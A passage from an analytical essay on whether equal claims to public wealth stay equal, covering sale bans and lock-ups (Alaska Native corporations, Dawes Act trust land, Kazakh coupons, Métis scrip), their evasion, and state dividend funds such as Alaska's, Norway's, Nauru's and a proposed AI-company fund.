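Although joining parcels together took generations, whole parcels changed owners easily. Weiman (1991), in *Peopling the Land by Lottery?*, studied the resale market after the 1820s land lotteries in western Georgia. Large slaveholders bought the best cotton land early, often before they moved there, and pushed small farmers onto poorer soil. Weiman blames the lottery itself for creating a land market that favored the rich.

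### Four features compared

These cases differ in four ways that should affect whether the first owners keep their equal claims: how well owners can judge the asset's value, whether they use it themselves, how cheaply a buyer can pool many claims, and whether control of the pooled asset is worth paying extra for.

| Case | Can holders judge its value? | Do they use it? | Cheap to pool? | Premium for control? | Result |
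|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian vouchers | Hardly | No | Yes | Very large | Many quick sales, often to people seeking control |
| British Columbia's free shares | Poorly | No | Yes, up to the 1% cap | None for the free shares, which had no votes | No dominant owner, but holders lost everything |
| British sales and windfalls | From the daily market price | No | Yes | Moderate, and shared with sellers | Many quick sales at fair prices |
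| State apartments | Well | Yes | No | Almost none | Most families still own a home |
| Georgia land | Poorly at first | Some did | No | Little, except from joining parcels | Quick resale of whole parcels, slow change in farm size |

Shares differ from land most in how easily a buyer can pool them. Suppose every owner has an even chance of agreeing to sell at the going price. An investor who wants a tenth of a company's shares can easily get them, because half the holders will sell and one share is as good as another. A farmer who needs three particular neighbors to sell has a one in eight chance, and a developer who needs ten has less than one in a thousand. Owners who know they are needed will also ask for a higher price.

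Whether owners use an asset themselves seems to matter separately from how hard it is to pool. Georgia's parcels were as hard to pool as apartments, but most winners lived elsewhere when they won, and a market for the land quickly developed. This suggests that large estates grow more slowly when assets are hard to pool, while living in or working an asset keeps its first owner from selling. British Columbia shows that a legal cap and shares without votes can remove the motive for buying up control, though they cannot make the company worth owning.

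Five cases can disprove a rule more easily than they can establish one. British sales and windfalls refute the idea that good courts keep people invested, and Russian apartments refute the idea that people inevitably lose what the state gives them when courts are bad. The cases don't establish how much each feature of an asset contributes, because the assets that people used were also hard to pool and impossible for a manager to strip of value. Any of these three features could explain most of the difference between apartments and vouchers. A home was also worth far more than a voucher, and people may simply take more care over a large gift. But Georgia's winners also received a large gift, and the poorest of them were no better off for it 18 years later.

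## What sale bans and lock-ups achieved, and how they were evaded

Many British shareholders sold within weeks even though the courts protected them, so good law alone will not keep equal claims equal. A more direct remedy is to forbid selling. A lock-up does this for a fixed period, while the holder of an inalienable claim may never sell it or give it away. Governments have tried both, in some cases for more than half a century. The results depended mainly on what people owned and who could end the ban.

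### Shares that money cannot buy

In *Equal Shares*, the economist Roemer (1996) gives the fullest design for an inalienable claim. He proposed an economy in which people would buy goods with ordinary money and company shares with coupons, and could not legally exchange one currency for the other. On reaching adulthood, every citizen would get an equal part of the coupon value of the economy's productive property. Shareholders would receive dividends in ordinary money and could vote for at least some company directors. They could sell their shares only for coupons and could not give either away. When they died, their shares and coupons would return to the state, which would redistribute them.

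The rules ban cash sales because, as Alexander explains in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the poor would otherwise immediately sell to the rich. The rules do let people swap one company's shares for another's, which still produces a price, so investors can signal that a company is doing badly.

Roemer's rules would also remove most of the slow drift toward inequality that comes from saving and inheritance. A thrifty person could not reinvest dividends in more shares, because dividends are paid in money and shares can be bought only with coupons. Luck would still matter, and Hahnel objects in *A Future for Socialism* that share trading would still make some people rich in dividends and others poor. If each person's holding had independent yearly shocks of 20 percent, the Gini coefficient within one generation would reach about 0.63 after 40 years, or about 0.35 with shocks of 10 percent.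 The next generation would start equal again.

Keeping coupons and cash apart is harder. A company could sell its machines and pay out the proceeds as one large dividend, so anyone desperate for money could turn coupons into cash by buying its shares. According to Bactra Review's *A Future for Socialism*, Roemer wanted to restrict international capital flows mainly to stop citizens from cashing in their coupons indirectly. Wonnell (1998) argued in *Roemer and Market Socialism* that the system would give firms, shareholders and officials perverse incentives. Roemer later outlined a different system in *A Design for Market Socialism* (2017), in which the state rents capital to firms and a flat income tax redistributes income, so citizens have no shares to sell.

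Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, apply the same idea to universal basic capital. They measure inequality by the variance of the logarithm of what people own, weighted by how much each kind of asset earns. Leaving out AI software, whose share of income they expect to vanish in the long run, the formula is

V = π²V(capital) + (1 − π)²V(labor) + 2π(1 − π)C

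where π is capital's share of income and C is the covariance between people's capital and their labor. At a capital share of 40 percent, the variance of capital has a weight of 0.16. At 90 percent its weight is 0.81, and as π approaches 1 nothing else matters. Equal capital holdings would then make incomes equal, and a return to concentrated holdings would undo the whole effect.

Growiec and his coauthors conclude that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate personal holdings, because otherwise the holdings' effect on inequality "would collapse". They state this in one sentence and do not model what sellers do with the money. The effect would collapse only if many people sold their holdings for too little or spent the proceeds. The Russian and Georgian evidence suggests that some people are likely to do so.

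The ban on accumulation has a drawback that they do not discuss. They expect the holdings to keep pace automatically with the growing stock of capital, but they will only if someone reinvests on everyone's behalf. Suppose equal claims cover half of all capital and pay out everything they earn, while private owners reinvest all of a 5 percent return. After 14 years, the equal claims would cover only a third of all capital. At a 30 percent return, their share would fall that far in between two and three years.

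### What holders give up

A shareholder who can sell can leave a badly run company. If many people sell, the share price falls, which is a sign to the remaining owners that something is wrong and makes the company a target for someone who thinks they could run it better. A sale ban keeps shareholders from leaving and removes the price signal. It also stops people from using the claim as collateral, since a bank will not lend against something it could never seize and sell.

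The ban does the most harm to the people who most need money. In the earlier example, the holder with unpaid bills would lose the $300 gain from selling, while a holder with savings would lose nothing, because they would not have sold at that price. If sales were allowed, some sellers would later regret them, but others would use the money to pay for an operation or keep their home. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a voluntary sale is a mistake, which is why Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020) put "mistakes" in quotation marks when they discuss such sales in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*.

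### Alaska's unsellable shares

In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by giving about 44 million acres and almost $1 billion to new corporations that they would own. Alaska Natives alive on December 18 of that year could enroll, and each generally received 100 shares in one of 12 regional corporations. Many also received 100 shares in a village corporation. A 13th regional corporation, for Natives living outside the state, got money but no land. Nobody could sell any of these shares for 20 years. (The corporations are separate from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays all residents.)

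By the 1980s many Natives feared that outsiders would buy the corporations, and with them the land, as soon as the lock-up ended in 1991. Some of the shares might have been cheap, since 44 corporations reported a loss for 1982 and 63 reported a profit, according to *Information on Alaska Native Corporations* (1983), a survey by GAO, the audit office of Congress. In early 1988 Congress turned the lock-up into a ban with no end date. A corporation's shareholders can still vote to lift the ban, but its board may start such a vote at most once every five years, according to the U.S. Code's *Duration of alienability restrictions*.

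The House had approved the change by 397 votes to 9, but several federal agencies wanted President Reagan to veto it. Bryan (1988), a White House lawyer, agreed with their reasons in *Enrolled Bill H.R. 278*. Congress had promised shareholders that they could sell at a fair value from 1991, and breaking that promise might count as taking their property, which the government would have to compensate. Bryan also objected to "save the Natives from themselves" provisions that Congress would never impose on other shareholders, and reported a suspicion that the corporations' boards supported the bill more than their members did. The boards did have an interest in it, because nobody can buy a company and replace its managers if its shares are not for sale. Reagan signed the bill a week later.

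Shareholders could vote to lift the ban, which partly answers the charge that it was paternalistic. *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (GAO, 2012) reports that no regional corporation had lifted its ban as of 2012. But shareholders may have kept the ban to protect income from federal contracts rather than because they liked it for its own sake. Corporations get special advantages in federal contracting if Natives hold a majority of their shares and votes, and some earned much of their revenue this way.

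The shares have spread to more people since 1971, from about 79,000 original shareholders to more than 111,000 by 2012. Heirs inherit shares, and five of the 13 regional corporations had voted to issue new ones to Natives born after the settlement. The ban kept ownership from concentrating but did not make the generations equal, because in the other eight corporations those born after the settlement had to wait for a relative to pass shares on.

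It also did not make the shares equally valuable. GAO collected the dividends that each regional corporation declared for 2010:

| Corporation | Shareholders | Dividend on 100 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic Slope | 11,090 | $6,426 |
| Cook Inlet | 7,986 | $3,542 |
| NANA | 12,923 | $1,400 |
| Doyon | 18,536 | $421 |
| Sealaska | 21,263 | $356 |
| Bering Straits | 6,455 | $235 |

If every shareholder of the 12 corporations had owned exactly 100 shares, the Gini coefficient of these dividends would have been about 0.57. Arctic Slope's shareholders, a tenth of the total, would have received about 41 percent of the money. Nobody had sold a share, so this inequality came from differences in the corporations' land and businesses. Arctic Slope had oil, for instance, and NANA owned the site of one of the world's largest zinc mines.

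Over the ten years to 2010, total dividends on 100 shares ranged from $550 to about $60,000, and were typically between $3,400 and $10,000. The gap was this wide even though the law requires corporations to pool 70 percent of their revenue from timber and minerals and divide it among the 12 regions by the number of Natives enrolled in each.

The ranking can change. Bering Straits paid the least in 2010, but in 2026 it made a special payment of $8.75 a share and will pay another $13.50 a share in the fall (Alaska News, *Bering Straits shareholders will get $13.50 a share, its highest regular payout*, 2026). Together, the two payments come to $2,225 on 100 shares. A village corporation in Bethel will pay $6.31 a share on December 10, plus $450 to each eligible Elder (Erickson, *Bethel Native Corporation announces annual shareholder distributions*, 2026). After 55 years, equal claims that people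 could not sell are still paying their holders or their holders' heirs, which none of the voucher programs can match.

But shareholders have had little power over the corporations' managers. Federal securities law does not apply to the corporations, because Congress saw no need for it while nobody could trade the shares. The sale ban therefore left them without outside supervision as well as without a share price. GAO found that some directors had served for up to 39 years and that some also worked for the corporation they supervised. Shareholders had lost nearly all the lawsuits against regional corporations that GAO identified. One had been settled and two were still pending.

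A sale ban can keep shareholders in a failing company. The 13th corporation received about $10,500 per shareholder and had to pay out at least half, which left it with no more than about $5,300 per shareholder. It became insolvent in 2007, and shareholders who saw trouble coming could not sell their shares.

There is little sign that managers of the other corporations kept the profits. In ANCSA Regional Association's *2017 ANCSA Economic Impact Report* (2019), the regional corporations reported that their dividends, scholarships and contributions to Native nonprofits had averaged 110.9 percent of net income for five years. These payouts do not show whether the profits should have been larger. Profits averaged $215.6 million a year on revenue of $8.6 billion, a margin of 2.5 percent. Without a share price, it is hard to tell whether such a thin margin reflects low-profit contract work, a policy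 of hiring shareholders or poor management.

The ban also depended on other rules. At least two regional corporations went bankrupt, and creditors could have taken land that no shareholder was allowed to sell. *ANCSA at 35* (2007) describes how Congress closed this gap by protecting undeveloped land from creditors. The federal government also sometimes intervened to keep corporations solvent. Alaska shows that a sale ban can last for generations when the state supports it, but not how the corporations would have done without that support.

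### Land held in trust

Some Native nations banned land sales long before Congress did. Cherokee and Creek authorities executed several prominent leaders for selling land without permission, according to ICT's *How US allotment policy devastated Native lands*. In the 1880s these nations still had large cattle ranches, and most of their members ran small farms.

The Dawes Act of 1887 broke up tribal land on many reservations. Heads of household received 160 acres, and single adults and orphans received 80. Reformers supported the act because they thought private property would help Native Americans assimilate, while politicians and speculators supported it because they wanted land for white settlers. To protect the new owners from these politicians and speculators, the reformers had the government hold each plot in trust for 25 years. During that time, the owners could use the land but not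 sell it.

The Burke Act of 1906 weakened the lock-up by letting officials give full title early to anyone they judged "competent", and agents on each reservation decided who qualified. *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households* (Dippel and Frye 2019) explains that the rule gave families a reason to prove themselves to the agent, and some did so by going to church or dressing like white settlers. Others received title without asking for it. Full title made the land taxable, so a family could lose it over unpaid taxes without deciding to sell.

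Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934. Most of the loss, around 60 million acres, was land that the government declared surplus after allotment and opened to outsiders. Restricting families' sales could not have prevented this loss, because no family had owned the land individually. About 27 million of the other acres lost had belonged to individual families. By 1934, about half of all allotments had passed from trust into full private ownership, according to UW–Madison's *Property rights land use and economic development* (2023).

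Congress ended allotment in 1934 and kept the remaining plots in trust indefinitely, which turned a lock-up into a permanent ban. It also made an unusual comparison possible, because plots with and without full title often lie side by side. Dippel, Frye and Leonard compared them on satellite images from 1974 to 2012, within areas two miles square. Agents might have granted full title first to better farmers or for better land, so they also used accidents of timing. Children born later received their plots in later waves and were less likely to get full title before 1934, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their land.

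Full title raised land use by about half a standard deviation. In later results from the same research, plots with full title were 13 percent more likely to have buildings and had 35 percent more land under cultivation. Dippel and colleagues estimate that full title adds between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre, or $156,000 to $762,000 for a 160-acre plot. Most of the gap in farming already existed in 1974, while the entire gap in buildings opened over the next four decades.

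One cause is the lack of collateral. Another is that heirs inherit the land undivided and own it together. If every owner leaves three heirs, a plot has 81 owners after four generations, each with a claim equal to about two acres. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2019) explain in *The Costs of ‘Tenancy in Common’* that the heirs must agree almost unanimously to sell the land or change its use. If each of the 81 had a 95 percent chance of agreeing to a project, all of them would agree less than 2 percent of the time. Russ and Stratmann count millions of such shared claims, according to their abstract in Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship on Property Institutions and Income Dissipation in Indian Country* (2014).

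These results show how well people use the land, not how well the original families did. A plot that a white settler bought cheaply in 1915 counts in favor of full title if it is productive today, even though the family that sold it has only whatever remains of the price. The comparison therefore measures how much the ban hurt the owners who kept their land, but not how much it protected them.

Individuals cannot sell tribal land either, but since 1974 development on it has pulled ahead of development on individual trust land as fast as development on land with full title has. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from dividing an unsellable asset among ever more heirs who must all agree, rather than from the sale ban alone. Dippel and his coauthors think that either full title or a return to tribal ownership would be better than the present trust, and that each tribe should choose for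 itself.

The trust also exposed families to the risk that the government would mismanage their money. In 2009 the government agreed to pay $3.4 billion to settle a lawsuit over its handling of money from these lands. It used more than half of that sum to buy small shares of land from willing heirs and return them to tribes.

### Kazakhstan's coupons

Kazakhstan banned the sale of its privatization coupons in 1993. City residents received 100 coupons each and rural residents 120. They could only hand the coupons to one of about 170 private investment funds, which then bid for company shares at auction.

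So nobody in Kazakhstan legally sold a claim for a few dollars, as 30 percent of Russians did. But the ban also strengthened the funds' position. Russians could sell for cash instead of using a fund, and Czechoslovaks could bid for shares themselves, so funds in both countries had to offer something that looked better. Kazakh funds competed only with each other, and people who trusted none of them could do nothing useful with their coupons.

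One fund, Butya-Kapital, gathered close to a tenth of all the coupons. Most people received little or nothing from their funds, and many of the funds later closed or became ordinary companies. The state was also partly responsible for the poor returns, because it kept many of the best oil and metals companies out of the coupon auctions and sold them separately, often to foreign investors. Still, the episode suggests that when people can't sell their certificates, the danger mostly comes from whoever collects them instead, unless equally strict rules apply to the collector.

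### How people sold what they could not sell

If a holder and a buyer both want a deal, they can usually find a way around a ban. The holder can promise to hand over payments as they arrive, borrow against them, or sign a power of attorney that lets the buyer act in the holder's name. Such deals are risky for buyers, because a court may refuse to enforce them. A buyer who values a claim at V, expects the deal to hold with probability p and spends k on arranging it will pay at most

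pV − k

If V is $200, p is 70 percent and k is $30, the buyer will pay at most $110. A weakly enforced ban can therefore leave people still selling, but for less money. Russia's reformers feared this outcome when they made vouchers tradable.

Canada's land grants to the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, involved several of these methods. From the 1870s to the 1920s, the government issued them scrip, certificates exchangeable for public land, in return for their land claims. Money scrip belonged to whoever held it. Land scrip was better protected because only the person named on it could exchange it, in person at a government land office.

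The office was often hundreds of miles away, and many holders signed with an X. Buyers had them sign a power of attorney or a blank transfer form, then paid someone else to pose as the holder at the office. Historians who traced samples of land scrip found that Métis families kept very little of the land. Few buyers were punished. In 1921 Parliament set a three-year limit on prosecutions for scrip fraud, when most of the offenses were already much older than that.

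Lawmakers also weakened the protection directly. Manitoba at first let Métis sellers cancel the sale of land they had been promised but had not yet received, but it ended that right for new sales in 1877.

Many recipients did not want this protection. In northern Alberta in 1899, Métis refused to accept scrip that limited their right to transfer it, and the government's commissioners agreed to make it payable to the bearer. Traders who had followed the commissioners reportedly paid about $70 to $130 for scrip with a face value of $240. This scrip could be traded freely, so the ban cannot explain the low prices. The sellers wanted cash, few buyers had made the journey, and farmland far to the south was of little use to people who lived by hunting, trapping and trade.

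Americans still sell restricted claims at comparable discounts. People who win compensation for a serious injury often receive it in monthly payments over several decades, partly so that they cannot spend it all at once. The settlement contracts usually forbid them to transfer the payments. In the 1990s, finance companies bought the payments anyway by having sellers redirect their checks to a new address and sign a power of attorney. Since 2002, buyers have had to pay a 40 percent federal tax on their discount unless a court first finds that the sale is in the seller's best interest.

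Courts approved some deals that were very bad for the sellers. In 2015 Terrence McCoy of *The Washington Post* reported on people in Baltimore who had suffered lead poisoning as children. One young woman sold payments with a present value of about $338,000 for less than $63,000. Freddie Gray, whose death after his arrest that year set off protests, had sold payments worth about $94,000 for about $18,300. These were extreme cases, with both sellers receiving less than a fifth of the value, but the company that bought the payments had offered lead victims only about a third of the present value on average in 2013. Federal regulators later accused it of paying a lawyer to give sellers cursory and supposedly independent advice.

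A loan can have much the same effect as a sale. U.S. law forbids veterans to sign over their pensions, so some lenders offered "advances" and collected repayment from the bank accounts where the pensions were deposited. *The New York Times* found in 2013 that pension advances to veterans and other retirees carried effective annual interest rates of 27 to 106 percent.

Trammell and Ho suggest that a government paying a universal basic income might restrict borrowing against future payments, as the law now does for Social Security. The Social Security protection is stronger than a clause in a settlement contract, because no judge can approve an exception and creditors generally cannot seize the benefit. Lenders can still collect once the money reaches the borrower's bank account, but they must rely on the borrower to keep the account open, which limits how many years of payments anyone will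 buy.

### Three restrictions compared

| Restriction | Examples | What it stopped | What it did not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lock-up | Dawes Act, 25 years; Alaska, first 20 years | Most open sales in the early years, when owners knew least | Early release by officials; sales after the end date |
| Permanent ban | Trust land since 1934; Alaska since 1988 | Buyouts by outsiders | Poor management; idle land; unequal results |
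| Ban on pledging | Social Security; veterans' pensions | Long-term borrowing and most seizures by creditors | Short loans repaid from a bank account |

A lock-up works poorly without a ban on pledging, because a long delay makes an early sale more tempting. Suppose an account will be worth $100,000 when it opens in 20 years. Someone who discounts the future at 25 percent a year values it today at about $1,150, while a buyer who discounts at 10 percent values it at about $14,900. If the holder can legally promise the money to the buyer, both will see almost any price between those two values as a good deal.

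The two lock-ups ended differently largely because officials could lift the first, while lifting the second took a shareholder vote. Under the Burke Act, officials released one family at a time, so a speculator needed only to find a family with debts. In Alaska, a buyer would first have to persuade the shareholders of a whole corporation to vote to allow sales. The original 20-year ban also gave Alaska Natives time to organize and get it extended.

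Alaska's ban was also easier to enforce. The corporations keep a list of their shareholders and pay dividends only to the people on it, whereas Canada's land offices dealt with strangers who presented paper documents. Anyone who secretly bought a share in Alaska would depend on the seller to forward the dividends for decades, and could not go to court if the seller stopped.

A permanent ban on sales does less damage to shares than to land. Trust land lies idle when dozens of heirs cannot agree or get a loan, but an Alaska share can pass to ten heirs without affecting how the corporation is run. However, Alaska's shareholders have no way to leave a bad corporation. Roemer's rule would let them swap their shares for another corporation's, though not for cash, and the swaps would also create a price. But some shareholders would choose better than others.

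## State funds that pay everyone an equal dividend

Alaska Native corporations keep their shares widely spread by forbidding shareholders to sell them. A state fund doesn't need that rule because residents have no shares to sell. The state owns the assets and pays every resident the same amount, so nobody can gain control of the fund by buying out people who are short of cash. Anyone who wants its money has to influence the officials who decide how much it pays, who qualifies, what it buys and how it votes its shares.

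### Alaska protects the principal but not the dividend

In 1976, with large oil revenues on the way, Alaskans amended their constitution to create the Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and related income must go into it. The state may invest this principal but cannot spend it without amending the constitution again. The fund held $91.9 billion on June 30, 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026).

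About 80 percent of that was principal. The rest was in an earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority. The constitution also protects only the number of dollars in the principal, not their purchasing power. To offset inflation, the legislature has to vote each year to move earnings into the principal. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, it moved nothing, although about $1.5 billion was due, and the money stayed in the earnings reserve. The next year's budget resumed the transfers.

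The Alaska legislature's first dividend plan, in 1980, would have paid residents $50 for each year they had lived in the state since statehood in 1959, so the longest-term residents would have received about 20 times as much as recent arrivals. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the plan down, and in 1982 Alaska paid every eligible resident $1,000.

The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the formula that the state then followed for more than three decades. If S is the fund's total realized income over the last five fiscal years and N is the number of eligible residents, each person receives

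½ × 0.21 × S / N

Since S covers five years, this pays out slightly more than half of an average year's income. Using five years also keeps one bad year in the markets from wiping out the dividend.

### Selling a dividend before it arrived

Residents had no shares to sell, but in the 1980s they could sign over their next dividend for cash. A pawnshop advertisement in an Alaska Legislature (1987) file offers $300 for a dividend check, though a full dividend had been $556 the year before. Williams (1992), in *Fiscal Note*, counted 1,282 dividends signed over to buyers in 1986, 3,567 in 1987 and 10,123 in 1988, when about 2 percent of Alaskans sold theirs.

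The state's revenue department banned these sales in 1989. One company bought several thousand dividends anyway and sued when the department refused to pay. In 1991 a judge ruled that the department had no authority to issue the ban. The legislature banned the sales in 1992, according to the Peninsula Clarion's *Alaskans can choose to assign PFDs to government* (2018). Residents may now sign over a dividend only to a government agency or a court. Creditors can still take most of a dividend, because the Alaska Statutes' *Sec. 43.23.140. Exemption of and levy on permanent fund dividends* (2024) protects only 20 percent.

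Even before the ban, people who sold their dividends gave up much less than Russians who sold their vouchers. Residents could apply for a dividend only in the year it was paid, and a state lawyer thought it "highly doubtful" that anyone would buy one before the resident had applied. Someone who sold the 1988 dividend for half its value therefore still received the 1989 dividend.

### The 2016 veto

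Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and left Alaska with a large deficit. In 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.36 billion for dividends, as the formula required, and Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut that to $696 million. Each resident got $1,022, about half the expected amount. The legislature never voted on overriding the veto, which would have required a three-quarters majority.

A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, with no possibility of a veto. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in August 2017. Alaska's constitution generally forbids lawmakers to reserve revenue for one purpose, because its framers wanted each legislature to weigh every program afresh. The court held that the amendment exempted money going into the fund from this rule, but not money coming out.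 The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

The formula is still law, but the legislature no longer follows it. Since mid-2018, a different rule has let the state withdraw up to 5 percent of the fund's five-year average value for the general budget. This draw now supplies about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to figures in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, so paying dividends leaves less money for services such as schools and health care.

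The 2026 budget shows how the bargaining works. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a full dividend of about $3,650. This would have left a deficit of $1.5 billion, equal to about half of the state's available reserves, according to the Alaska Office of Management and Budget's *Overview of the FY2027 Governor's Budget* (2026). An early House draft used $0 as a placeholder. A House committee then added the full dividend by six votes to five, though its leaders called that just as implausible as $0, according to the Juneau Independent. The full House approved $1,500, and the Senate cut this to $1,000, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026). Lawmakers also added $200 of "energy relief" because a war between the United States and Iran had raised oil prices and, as a result, state revenue (KSTK, 2026).

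The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) confirms the total of $1,200. The old formula would have paid each recipient about $4,000, more than three times as much. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Celebrating 50 Years* (2026), realized income averaged $5.01 billion a year from fiscal 2021 to 2025, or $25.1 billion in total. Replacing 2021's $8.0 billion with 2026's $8.2 billion gives $25.3 billion for fiscal 2022 to 2026. The old formula would have distributed half of 21 percent of that, or $2.66 billion, among the 650,000 to 675,000 recipients implied by the budget documents. The governor's figure was lower because his office made its estimate before the fund's strong year ended.

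| Year | Paid to each person | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | About $2,000 under the formula |
| 2021 | About $1,100 | $2,350 in the governor's proposal |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Includes $662 of energy relief |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Includes $298 of energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $3,892 under the formula, by the governor's estimate |
| 2026 | $1,200 | About $4,000 under the formula |

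Over 2025 and 2026, a family of four received about $23,000 less than the dividend formula would have paid. Alaska has no personal income tax or statewide sales tax, so cutting the dividend works like a tax that takes the same amount from a surgeon as from a child in a poor village. Everyone still received the same dividend, but the cut took a much larger share of poor residents' income.

Still, this is very different from what happened in Russia, because the money stayed with the state, which spent much of it on services that Alaskans use. Fortune (2025) reports that most lawmakers consider the formula unaffordable, and they may be right unless Alaska introduces new taxes or cuts services. Residents lost the assurance that the fund's income would reach them in cash.

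### Norway kept its fund and Nauru lost one

Norway's oil fund pays no dividend. It manages more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect. Its money can leave only as a transfer to the national budget. Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline that, over time, they should spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated that return at 4 percent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. At 3 percent, the fund supports about $11,700 of public spending per citizen each year.

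The guideline is not in Norway's constitution, and it allows extra spending in a recession. It has lasted because the main parties accept it. Alaska's principal has stronger legal protection, but Norway's politicians agree more firmly about how to spend the income. Norway's fund also pays no individual checks, which gives Norwegians less to fight over.

After independence in 1968, Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, also put part of its phosphate earnings into a trust meant to support the population once the mines ran out. By common estimates, the trust was worth about A$1.3 billion in 1991 and about A$140 million a decade later. Governments kept spending as phosphate income fell, and borrowed against the trust's property to cover their deficits. Advisers steered money into bad investments and frauds, and Nauru financed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that soon closed.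 In 2004, creditors took control of major properties, including a Melbourne skyscraper.

| | Norway | Nauru's phosphate trust |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals | Only to the budget, at about 3% a year over time | No limit that governments respected |
| Borrowing | The state does not pledge the fund's assets | The state borrowed heavily against them |
| Investments | Small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, plus bonds and property | Large properties and speculative ventures |
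| Accounts | Regular, with every shareholding listed | Little reliable public information |

Norway also had advantages besides its rules. It was already a rich democracy with an experienced civil service when it found oil, while Nauru had a tiny government and few people who could check its advisers' work. But Nauru's government evidently thought that stricter rules would have helped. It has since set up a new trust with foreign donors, who help oversee it, and has barred withdrawals for roughly the first two decades.

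### Who would control Sanders's fund?

Sanders's bill would put half the stock of large AI companies into a fund run by seven commissioners. The president would choose them from a list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Besides the chair and vice chair, there would be one seat each for labor, large-fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety, according to the U.S. Senate summary. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

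Four is a majority of seven, however, so one party could still control the commission. With half the votes in a company, the commission could block any resolution that needed a majority and would need almost no outside support to pass its own. Four people could then direct most of the American AI industry. A president who could dismiss commissioners at will would personally hold much of that power.

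The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. None of these goals is to pay citizens as much as possible, and no seat is reserved for a representative of the recipients. This design is defensible, since a shareholder that cared only about dividends might oppose expensive safety measures. But citizens could lose income through decisions made inside the companies, before any dividend is paid.

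The 5 percent payout resembles Alaska's draw, but Alaska averages the fund's value over five years, while the summary of Sanders's bill mentions only market value. If AI shares lost half their value after four steady years, a payout based on current value would fall by 50 percent at once, while one based on a five-year average would fall by 10 percent.

The fund may also have too little cash to pay the $1,000 a person in Sanders's announcement. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), who support public ownership in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, expect the shares to bring in only tens of billions of dollars a year at current valuations. Even $50 billion would come to about $150 a person.

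Part of any payout would also go to public services, as in Alaska, where the basic $1,000 dividend in 2026 used about a sixth of the year's draw. If Congress spent the same share of a full $350 billion payout on direct payments, each American would get around $170.

### Politics, regulation and a single industry

Critics fear that politicians would run the companies for their own purposes. Wilkins and Tucker concede that a future administration might use its shareholder votes to enrich the president's family, or might defer to managers and not vote at all. They want Congress to supervise how the government votes its shares. They also think this influence is the main reason to own the shares, because voters currently have no say in how AI companies design their products or power their data centers.

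One example is U.S. Steel, which reopened an Illinois plant after the Trump administration gained partial control. That was good for the steelworkers, but an owner who wants jobs may accept lower profits, as Moscow's government did at the truck maker ZIL.

Wilkins and Tucker also point to Norway, whose fund has used its votes to restrain executive pay and press companies to cut emissions. But Norway's fund has two limits that Sanders's commission would not have. It may hold no more than 10 percent of a listed company's votes, and it usually holds far less, so other shareholders can outvote it. It also invests only abroad, which keeps Norwegian politicians from using it to steer domestic firms.

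A government that profits from AI companies may also be reluctant to regulate them. Prospect suggests that Altman might see a 5 percent stake as a small price for avoiding rules that would slow OpenAI down, and notes that Norway still issues licenses for Arctic oil and gas. Taxes already create some of this conflict. With a 21 percent corporate tax, the federal government gets 21 cents of each extra dollar of taxable profit. If the company paid out its profits, owning 5 percent of it would raise the government's total to about 25 cents, and owning half would raise it to about 60 cents.

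By this measure, OpenAI's offer would hardly change the government's interest, while Sanders's bill would nearly triple it. The effect on voters might be larger than this calculation suggests, because people notice a check they associate with an AI company more than they notice corporate tax revenue. Sanders responds that the commission could use its votes to make companies safer from within. The commission might do so, as long as the members of Congress who spend the payout did not press it to put profits first.

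The last objection is that the fund would own only one kind of company. Alaska law requires the state fund's managers to diversify, and the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) warns that even the main American stock index depends heavily on a single sector. Bernie Sanders's Senate office replies that if AI shares fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would lose income. A better reply is that AI shares should do best if AI replaces workers, which is when people would most need the money. The fund could keep some of that protection while gradually exchanging part of its holdings for other assets, though it would give up shareholder votes with the shares.

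In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, Schena (2026) cites a June 2026 survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported Sanders's basic idea. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, finds the idea appealing but doubts that Washington has the consensus and discipline to run such a fund well.

### One vote or a million sales

The first owners of personal shares sell them gradually, and no single sale is large enough to alarm the public. If 3 percent of the remaining holders sell each year, fewer than half of the original owners still have their shares after 25 years. Sellers can buy back in, but they have to pay, usually at a higher price if the companies have done well.

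A pooled dividend can fall for everyone in a day, as it did in Alaska in 2016. But it can also rise again for everyone, including people who were too poor or too careless to have kept a share. Suppose that a legislature cuts a full dividend with probability c each year, and restores a cut one with probability r. In the long run, the proportion of years with a full dividend is

r / (r + c)

If c is 10 percent and r is 20 percent, people receive the full amount in two out of three years over the long run. For someone who has sold a share and can't afford to buy another, r is zero, so the long-run fraction of years with full payment is also zero.

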